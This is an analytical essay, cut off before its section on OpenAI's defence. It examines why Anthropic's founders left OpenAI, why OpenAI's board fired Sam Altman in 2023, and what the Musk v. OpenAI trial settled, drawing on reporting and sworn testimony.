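The fullest account of the split is a Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished. In *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Harvey (2026) described the investigation as new on March 30, 2026, and summarized the story as a "personal falling-out that became an ideological split".

Hagey and Jin begin with a disagreement about ideas. In early 2016, Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a group house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé. Brockman, who knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, often visited. One day he argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers needed to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky thought broadcasting the boldest forecasts might be unwise, and Dario said it would be better to tell the government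 first on sensitive questions.

Brockman concluded that the two men did not want the public to know what was happening. Years later he came to see the exchange as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison flatters OpenAI, and Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken people on what AI may do to society. Still, they had this argument before Amodei joined OpenAI, so it can't have grown out of a fight about jobs there.

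Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and at first stayed up late with Brockman training AI agents to play video games. The layoffs that Musk prompted in 2017 upset Amodei, who watched colleagues lose their jobs one by one and thought it needlessly cruel. One of those laid off later co-founded Anthropic. That autumn Amodei considered quitting over a different issue, Brockman's idea of selling AGI to governments, which raised the question of who should control it.

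When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised him this. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman could technically have kept both promises, because being able to fire the chief executive is different from running the company. But Amodei had made his condition clear, and he could reasonably feel that Altman had told each side what it wanted to hear.

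The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford, a researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, turned Brockman down and offered to step down as its head rather than let him in. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified to be caught in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

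This episode is the best evidence for the view that the split was about power. Hagey and Jin report only one reason from Amodei's list, and it has nothing to do with safety. The language project did turn out to be OpenAI's most important, so either worry about AGI or mere ambition could have made someone care a great deal about who ran it.

Amodei also felt that he did not get enough credit. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and he was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with former President Barack Obama that nobody had invited him to. In 2019 he asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board in a November email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

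A few months later Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her, and the siblings began shouting at him.

By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review each other in writing. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power and inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way. He had shown it to Altman beforehand, and Altman had called it "tough but fair". Amodei rebutted the review point by point, and at one stage Brockman offered to withdraw it.

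Few people could have given Hagey and Jin a firsthand account of the scene in the conference room, and most of those who could now have large financial stakes in one company or the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* says the investigation offers plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also shows slights, power struggles and Amodei's constant feeling that others overlooked him. That seems right, although the evidence is uneven. The disputes over the proposed sale of AGI and the Microsoft contract were about OpenAI's direction, but most of what Hagey and Jin report from 2018 to early 2020 concerns who was in charge, who got the credit and who had told the truth.

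### The exit memo and the terms for staying

In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo about two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public good" company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

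Amodei wrote the memo as he was leaving, so it is better evidence of his reasons than anything he has said in interviews. It supports Kahn's account that the founders objected to OpenAI's commercial emphasis. However, Amodei had already decided to go when he wrote it, and some of the colleagues who read it may have been wondering whether to join him. He therefore had reason to describe the split as a matter of principle rather than a dispute over Brockman and the Obama meeting, which would have been less likely to persuade them.

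Hagey and Jin do not explain what the percentages measured, which could be spending, staff, or how much each aim should count when the two conflict. On any of these readings, Amodei meant to sell something from the start. He told Kahn that the founders "didn't have any idea about how we would make money", which is compatible with the memo if they expected to have a business but did not know what kind.

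Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and in February Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". A company of that size is hard to describe as one-quarter market. Amodei argues that the business serves the mission. He told Chang that a company whose business model conflicts with its values ends up betraying them or becoming irrelevant. Anthropic therefore chose to sell mainly to businesses, which value trust, and tried to avoid the consumer market, where companies profit from holding people's attention. In the 2020 memo he treated the public good and the market as things to balance against each other, but he now argues that choosing the right customers mostly removes the conflict.

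Altman went to Amodei's house late in 2020 to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. Neither condition was a safety measure, and if OpenAI had met them, he might have stayed at a company with the same products and Microsoft contract. He therefore seems to have cared more about who ran OpenAI than about any single policy. His demand to report to the board is consistent with believing Altman was dishonest, but also with simply wanting more power.

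Slights to Amodei cannot fully explain why nearly a dozen colleagues also gave up jobs at a leading laboratory. They may have shared his worries about safety, but they may also have been loyal to him or attracted by the chance to start a company. Six of them celebrated their last day at OpenAI with Amodei on a video call, according to Rajiv Singh's article *Anthropic* in Open Magazine.

### OpenAI's side

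OpenAI's leaders had some reason to think Amodei was impossible to satisfy. By the end of 2019 they had kept Brockman off the language project, promoted Amodei and promised him equal publicity. A year later he wanted to report to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Someone had probably also complained that Amodei ran down other people's projects, since Altman told the directors about his promise not to.

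Sutskever testified about Amodei's terms in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on October 1, 2025. OpenAI's lawyer asked about a memo Sutskever had written for some of the directors in 2023, in which he faulted Altman for "not taking a firm position" when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Asked whether the terms were fair, Sutskever said he did not have "precise enough knowledge" of them, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

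Loyalty to Altman does not explain this answer, since the same memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying. But Sutskever had other interests. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he would have lost authority if Amodei had run all of its research, and Amodei had insisted in 2018 that Sutskever not be in charge. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Because of these interests and his admitted lack of detailed knowledge, his view that the terms were unfair deserves only modest weight.

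Sutskever's testimony is more useful as evidence of how Altman dealt with people. He and Amodei were on opposite sides of this dispute, yet both complained that Altman would not give people a straight answer. Their agreement is better evidence than Amodei's word alone, although Sutskever relied heavily on what Mira Murati had told him, and she may not have witnessed everything she described.

### Holden Karnofsky's ties to both companies

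Karnofsky was close to both sides. In 2016 he was setting up Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker inspired by effective altruism. That movement uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Amodei told Chang that he had advised Open Philanthropy on biology and on health in poor countries. Karnofsky later married Daniela and sat on OpenAI's board, where he objected to the capped-profit plan in 2019.

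Daniela's husband was a director when Altman accused the siblings of stirring up complaints to the board. That helps explain why Altman worried about what the directors were hearing, but it does not make the accusation true, and the executive he named as his source did not support it. OpenAI could also fairly have refused Amodei's final demand solely because he was asking to report to a board that included his brother-in-law.

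Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged pushing the company to loosen its safety pledge.

### Whether they sped up the race they feared

Some critics accept that the founders feared AGI but blame them for bringing it closer. Kahn writes that Amodei "helped create this race", because in 2020, while still at OpenAI, he helped formulate the scaling laws. These describe how a model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and computing power. Companies that believed in the laws could expect to get a better model by spending more, and they began to spend huge sums.

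Amodei says GPT-2 and GPT-3 began as a by-product of safety work. According to The Decoder's summary of the podcast, he and his future co-founders were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. The technique did not work on the small GPT-1 models, so the team built larger ones to test it on.

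This reasonably explains why safety researchers wanted a bigger model, but not why they published how reliably bigger models improve, or why OpenAI sold access to the model. Amodei can reply that others made the decisions about release, which is one of his stated reasons for leaving. He has less of an excuse for publishing the scaling laws, since he helped work them out. By his own early account, the founders were already convinced that more computing power would keep producing better models, so they could have foreseen how rivals would act on the same belief.

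When the founders left to start Anthropic, they added another competitor to the AI race, and OpenAI lost many of the people most worried about safety. Whether this made AI safer depends on how much they could have changed if they had stayed. Dario Amodei led the GPT-3 project and still thought he had no say in the decisions that mattered.

Anthropic's conduct in 2022 is the best evidence that its founders meant what they said about a race. Rajiv Singh describes a company of about 50 people that had a working chatbot that summer. Some employees feared that releasing it would make other laboratories release their own sooner, with less testing. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold Claude back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 and became famous, and Anthropic did not formally introduce Claude until the following March. Two years later Amodei said of the decision, "I suspect it was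 the right thing to do". Anthropic gave up a large commercial advantage by waiting, though nobody there could have known how large. The delay did not prevent the race, and it showed that one cautious company could do little to slow the others.

Critics see less of this restraint now. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, says that the company warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signatories. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

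Anthropic replied to Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. Amodei's main example is Anthropic's published policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. He says it gave people at other companies "permission" to argue for something similar. He told Chang that he puts the chance of civilizational collapse at 10% to 25%, and that Anthropic lowers it on balance. Checking that claim would require knowing how fast and how carefully OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

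## Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023

Nearly three years after Dario Amodei left OpenAI, its board fired Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned in less than five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats. The board gave few details at the time. Some people thought it had fired Altman over safety, while others pointed to dishonesty, his treatment of other executives, a struggle for power, or the influence of people close to Anthropic.

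### From the firing to the return

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in autumn 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

- Thursday, November 16: Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes it).
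- Friday, November 17: Sutskever called Altman, who was at a Formula 1 race in Las Vegas, and read him a short statement. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. Microsoft learned of the plan moments beforehand. Within hours the investment firm Thrive paused a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell shares.
- Saturday, November 18: Altman was organizing his return from his house in San Francisco. That day or the next, the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic.
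- Sunday, November 19: The board announced that it stood by its decision. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.
- Monday, November 20: Sutskever signed a staff letter demanding Altman's return. More than 750 employees eventually signed, threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all.
- Tuesday, November 21: Altman and the board agreed on his return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined him.

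The employees' letter is weak evidence that the board was wrong. Farrow and Marantz, whose New Yorker investigation supplies many of these details, report that Thrive suggested it would complete its deal to buy employees' shares only if Altman returned. This gave employees who wanted to sell a reason to want him back. Some who hesitated to sign got calls from colleagues pleading with them to do so.

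Employees also had little information about the board's reasons. The Decoder relayed a report that Sutskever had offered staff two possible reasons: Altman had given two people the same project, or had given two board members different opinions of an employee. Neither sounds like grounds for firing the head of a company, so employees could reasonably suspect that the board was hiding its real reason or had none. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing.

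### Sutskever's memo and how he checked it

Sutskever gave a much fuller account in his October 2025 deposition. He had been discussing Altman with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives, and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination".

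Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memos, describe about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, including phone photos of screens.

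Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about his claims, and he had checked very few of them. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever had not asked Lightcap. Murati also told him that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he wrote that down without asking Brockman because "it didn't occur to me". He accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati, but did not speak to a colleague who had sat in on their meetings.

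"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," Sutskever said. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he still thought secondhand knowledge was useful as a reason to investigate further. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to several people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether any of the directors had done so.

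Sutskever's unchecked claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator was disputed but had some basis. Farrow and Marantz later interviewed several Y Combinator founders and partners and concluded that the departure was not entirely mutual. They report that Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham has said publicly that the partners only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and Altman denies that they fired him. Sutskever also had firsthand knowledge of at least one episode, in which he said Altman told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run.

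The secrecy partly explains the lack of checking, since calling any witness might have alerted Altman. It also meant he had no chance to correct mistakes. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", which he attributed to the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

He had nonetheless been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Reuters reported from the 2026 trial that he spent about a year gathering evidence, but he sounds less methodical in his deposition. There he said that "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several directors then left in quick succession. He seems to have held a grievance for a long time, then acted hastily when he had the votes.

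### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main language model. According to Murati, Altman told her the legal department had decided that the model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed OpenAI's models before release. She asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, who replied on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

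Under oath, Murati answered "No" when asked whether Altman had told her the truth. But she also said she made sure the model went through the review, to be safe (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

The exchange with Kwon is good evidence that Altman told Murati something untrue, but weaker evidence that he lied, because he could have misunderstood Kwon. An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

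Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and in 2025 he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, but he had only heard about it secondhand.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented a more damaging version. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the jury had watched Murati's testimony the day before, and if she was right, Altman had not released the model without a review. The remaining complaint would be smaller but still serious, that the company might have skipped the review if Murati had taken Altman's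 word for it.

### What Toner and McCauley had seen for themselves

Toner and McCauley had reasons to distrust Altman apart from Murati's screenshots. According to Farrow and Marantz, he assured directors at a meeting in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved various features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, which let users adapt the model to particular tasks and use it as a personal assistant.

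As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the technology there without completing a required safety review. The directors' complaint against Altman was that he hadn't told them about this during many hours of briefings.

Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) summarizes her testimony that she was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about this. OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so Altman may not have thought the launch worth mentioning. That explanation doesn't apply to the India release, which had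 bypassed a required review.

Another source of distrust was OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in young companies. At a dinner, guests asked D'Angelo about conflicts of interest involving the fund. He emailed the board for an explanation, and the directors learned that Altman, as Toner understood it, owned the fund. She told lawyers that this worried the board because he sat on it as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces this testimony and an exchange in which McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the firing.

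| Incident | Did it concern safety oversight? | Did it involve a false or missing statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's delays over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Yes | No |
| His statement that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| His failure to disclose the release in India | Yes | Yes |
| His failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Partly | Yes |
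| His claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board | No | Yes |
| His claim that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Yes | Yes |

The lawyer supplied this list and McCauley agreed to each item, so the choice of incidents and the wording are partly the lawyer's. But Toner had given similar reasons in a 2024 podcast, before her deposition. She said that Altman could always find an innocuous explanation for a single incident, but after years of such incidents the four directors decided that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune (2024)). In her video testimony, she again described a pattern "related to his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, and said there was "no one single cause".

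McCauley told the jury that the board had "buckets of concerns" and that others at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty. The headline of Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, comes from this part of her testimony.

Altman rejected all the accusations. When Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading them, he said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He was more forthcoming with Farrow and Marantz, telling them the criticism came from his having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. That could explain why he would tell two people different things about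 their jobs, but it is a poor explanation for telling directors that a panel had approved something it hadn't.

The best supported of the five explanations is that Altman was dishonest with the board. The directors gave this reason the day they fired him, two of them repeated it under oath, and some of the incidents are documented. All four directors had an interest in justifying a decision that went badly, but Toner and McCauley were describing events they had taken part in.

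### Murati and the executives' complaints

Murati's complaints about Altman predated Sutskever's memo. In a document dated September 30, 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She wanted him to bring his concerns about her work to her directly, rather than hear them from others. She said he often told her that OpenAI was moving too slowly and that he didn't really know what was going on.

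Her testimony supports the management explanation without ruling out the safety one. She called her criticism "completely management related" and said that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But her best example, the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, also concerned safety, because Altman's unreliable word affected whether the model got a safety review. She may have thought of it as a management problem because she was the manager who had to deal with it.

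Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and thought they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She was the first to sign the employees' letter. From Sunday evening into Monday, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return, and at about 2:30 a.m. she told him things looked "directionally very bad". A few hours later she asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to Hassabis or Musk.

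Murati had told the board she would serve as interim chief executive only if the directors could legitimize their decision. Toner thought Murati failed to see that her own support would have legitimized it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She added that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in her conversations with them.

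Murati's position was more consistent than this suggests, because someone can report a boss's faults without wanting the board to fire him. Sutskever also said he did not clearly remember showing her the final memo. She told Farrow and Marantz that the board had asked for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate. But she kept quiet about her part, which left the directors without their most credible witness. The employees might have taken the board's vague statement more seriously if they had known that their new chief executive had supplied much of the evidence.

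The management complaints help explain the timing. According to Toner, Sutskever's approach started the discussions that led to the firing, and his and Murati's concerns added significantly to the board's own. The complaints explain the decision less well, because the directors could have responded with a warning or an inquiry if they had still trusted Altman to tell them the truth.

### The struggle over board seats

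Altman and the independent directors had been competing for control of the board for months. In April 2023, Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a chatbot, Poe, that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected because the directors had agreed that a company posed a disqualifying conflict only if it trained rival models, and Quora did not. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

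Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about this. Toner testified that she later learned Altman had either not spoken to D'Angelo or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

The directors were also deadlocked over new members. They considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. Altman also wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a Republican politician whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea when three directors said it was very inappropriate.

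In October Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic on safety. Sutskever thought doing so was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. Altman therefore had a reasonable complaint. Toner says he then lied to other directors to get her off the board, and McCauley confirmed that Altman had misrepresented her opinion of Toner.

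If Toner had left and nobody had replaced her, the board would have had five members. Assuming that Altman and Brockman voted together, removing Altman would have required the votes of all three others. His opponents had good reason to act before they lost her vote, which may also have contributed to the haste.

The power struggle was therefore real, but both sides were fighting over whether the board could supervise the chief executive. The independent directors had little to gain personally, and did not take the top job for themselves. Sutskever had more at stake, and his grievance was partly about his own position, since he complained in the memo that Altman had set Pachocki against him. But he also held about $4 billion in OpenAI shares at the time, which firing Altman put at risk. The shares gave him an obvious motive to change sides three days later. He denied having worried about them,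 and said he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed" if Altman did not return.

In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider. That is a fair description, but Altman himself helped cause the failure during those five days.

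### The merger proposal and the ties to Anthropic

Altman's side offered the fifth explanation almost immediately. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who advised him that weekend, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup. OpenAI's lawyer returned to this idea in Sutskever's deposition, asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and that organization's link, through Karnofsky, to the Amodeis. The Amodeis had quarreled with Altman before they left OpenAI.

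The main evidence for Anthropic's involvement is the proposed merger. Sutskever testified that a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership" came on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call. They then held another call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, and said the talks lasted "extremely briefly".

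Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive of them. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Toner said she had not made the call happen and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. The same article says Sutskever identified her as suggesting the merger, which goes further than his testimony. At the trial, asked about Dario Amodei as a possible chief executive, Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. Her two statements are compatible, since a director can consider an option without supporting it. Sutskever may have mistaken her willingness to discuss the merger for enthusiasm.

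Palazzolo reported that week in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. She did not name her source in that passage, but she was writing within days of the events, before anyone knew there would be sworn testimony about them.

Every account places the merger talks after the firing, when OpenAI's executives were in revolt and the directors needed someone to run the company, so the talks do not explain the firing. Directors who aimed to hand OpenAI to Anthropic are unlikely to have started by promoting Murati, or to have hired Shear when the merger talks failed. Sutskever, who wrote the memo making the case against Altman, opposed the merger and testified that he had heard only speculation about Anthropic contacting directors.

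A weaker version of the explanation is harder to dismiss. Toner admired Anthropic's approach to safety and moved in some of the same circles as its founders, and she may have judged Altman more harshly and been readier to act as a result. But this doesn't explain the votes of D'Angelo, whose company was a customer of both laboratories, or of Sutskever, who had opposed Amodei in OpenAI's internal disputes.

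### Toner's remark about destroying the company

During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever paraphrased Toner as replying that it would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

The remark sounded fanatical to people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI, but it follows from the Charter, which treated the company only as a means to its mission. If OpenAI was likely to build AGI dangerously, humanity might be better off without the company.

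Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right that destroying OpenAI was consistent with its mission, but he thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. He seems to have judged the likely consequences better than she did. Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, so destroying OpenAI would probably have moved the same researchers, under the same chief executive, to an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit board above it. Toner may have meant only to reject the executives' claim that saving the company was always part of the mission, but it was a disastrous argument to make to employees who were deciding whether to leave.

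### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an investigation of Altman a condition of their leaving. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions and returned Altman to the board. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, which is consistent with Sutskever's testimony.

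OpenAI released no report. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that WilmerHale never wrote one and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor did not contradict this, saying the briefings left "no need for a formal written report". One person close to the inquiry said Taylor's and Summers's personal lawyers had advised against putting the findings in writing. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had also received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

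Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. An employee whom the investigators interviewed said they cared only about "the narrow range of what happened during the board drama". Some of the lawyers involved called the review independent and comprehensive. Sutskever, whom the investigators also interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. McCauley, however, worried that Taylor would be partial to Altman, who had proposed him as a director before the firing. During the negotiations, Altman had texted Nadella a plan in which he would return as chief executive "and then bret handles the investigation".

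Without a written report, outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions or whether it examined the incidents that McCauley listed. The summary is still useful evidence of the board's motive, because it attributes the firing to lost trust, as the directors did, but it is much weaker evidence that Altman deserved to be trusted.

### Whether safety and candor were separate reasons

Several people with little else in common have denied that the board fired Altman over safety. Shear said within days that the directors had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In December 2023, Toner said that the issue was trust, not AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). WilmerHale agreed. No evidence from the trial identifies a model that the directors wanted to stop or a research program they wanted to slow down.

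But the directors' words and actions at the time suggest that they distrusted Altman partly because of what he was building. Before the firing, Sutskever told another director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button". On the Sunday night, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". The board said in a statement that day that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company "in the manner it was mandated to do".

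The directors' mandate was to put the mission ahead of profit, and safety was a large part of that mission. They did not run tests or sit in on product meetings, so they depended on Altman to tell them which models had passed review. When he wrongly told them that GPT-4's features had passed, they could no longer judge whether OpenAI was being safe. Schizer made the same connection at the trial, where he treated safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission and reliable information as the board's right. Musk was paying him $1,500 an hour, but the point doesn't depend on his expertise. McCauley testified that she had doubted the board's oversight just as "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

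The denials are therefore accurate but narrow. The directors had no dispute with Altman over a particular danger, but they thought he had made it impossible for them to watch for one. Some of their other complaints, such as those about the startup fund and the attempt to remove Toner, could have led any company's board to fire its chief executive. If Altman had pursued the same products at the same speed but told the directors everything, they might well have kept him.

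## What the Musk v. OpenAI trial did and did not settle

Much of the sworn testimony about Altman's firing comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business that made its leaders rich. Three weeks later a jury found that he had sued too late, and did not decide whether he was right.

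### The claims that reached the jury

Musk filed the suit on August 5, 2024. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, because she thought it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial because the public had a lot at stake if the conversion was unlawful.

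Three days before jury selection, the judge dismissed Musk's fraud claims at his own suggestion, Reuters reported. *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the filing in which his lawyers said they wanted to streamline the case. Dropping the claims also meant that Musk no longer had to prove he had reasonably relied on what Altman and Brockman told him. That would have been difficult, because he had testified in his deposition that he began to suspect them in 2017. The jury would therefore not decide whether the two men had knowingly deceived him, the question that bears most directly on their motives.

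The main remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust exists when a donor hands over property, intends to create a trust, and gives it a specific charitable purpose. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers told jurors a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, while a gift to the hospital generally does not. Musk therefore had to prove that his $38 million came with terms and that OpenAI broke them. In his deposition he named two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. At trial his side described the purpose as developing AI safely and on an open-source basis, to benefit humanity and not to enrich anyone.

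To prove the other claim, unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants received a benefit at his expense and unjustly kept it. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

Before trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gives up legal control of the money in return for an immediate tax deduction. Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* held that a donor who sets terms can enforce them even if he pays through an intermediary. If she had ruled the other way, most of the testimony about OpenAI's founding would not have been heard.

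### OpenAI's defence

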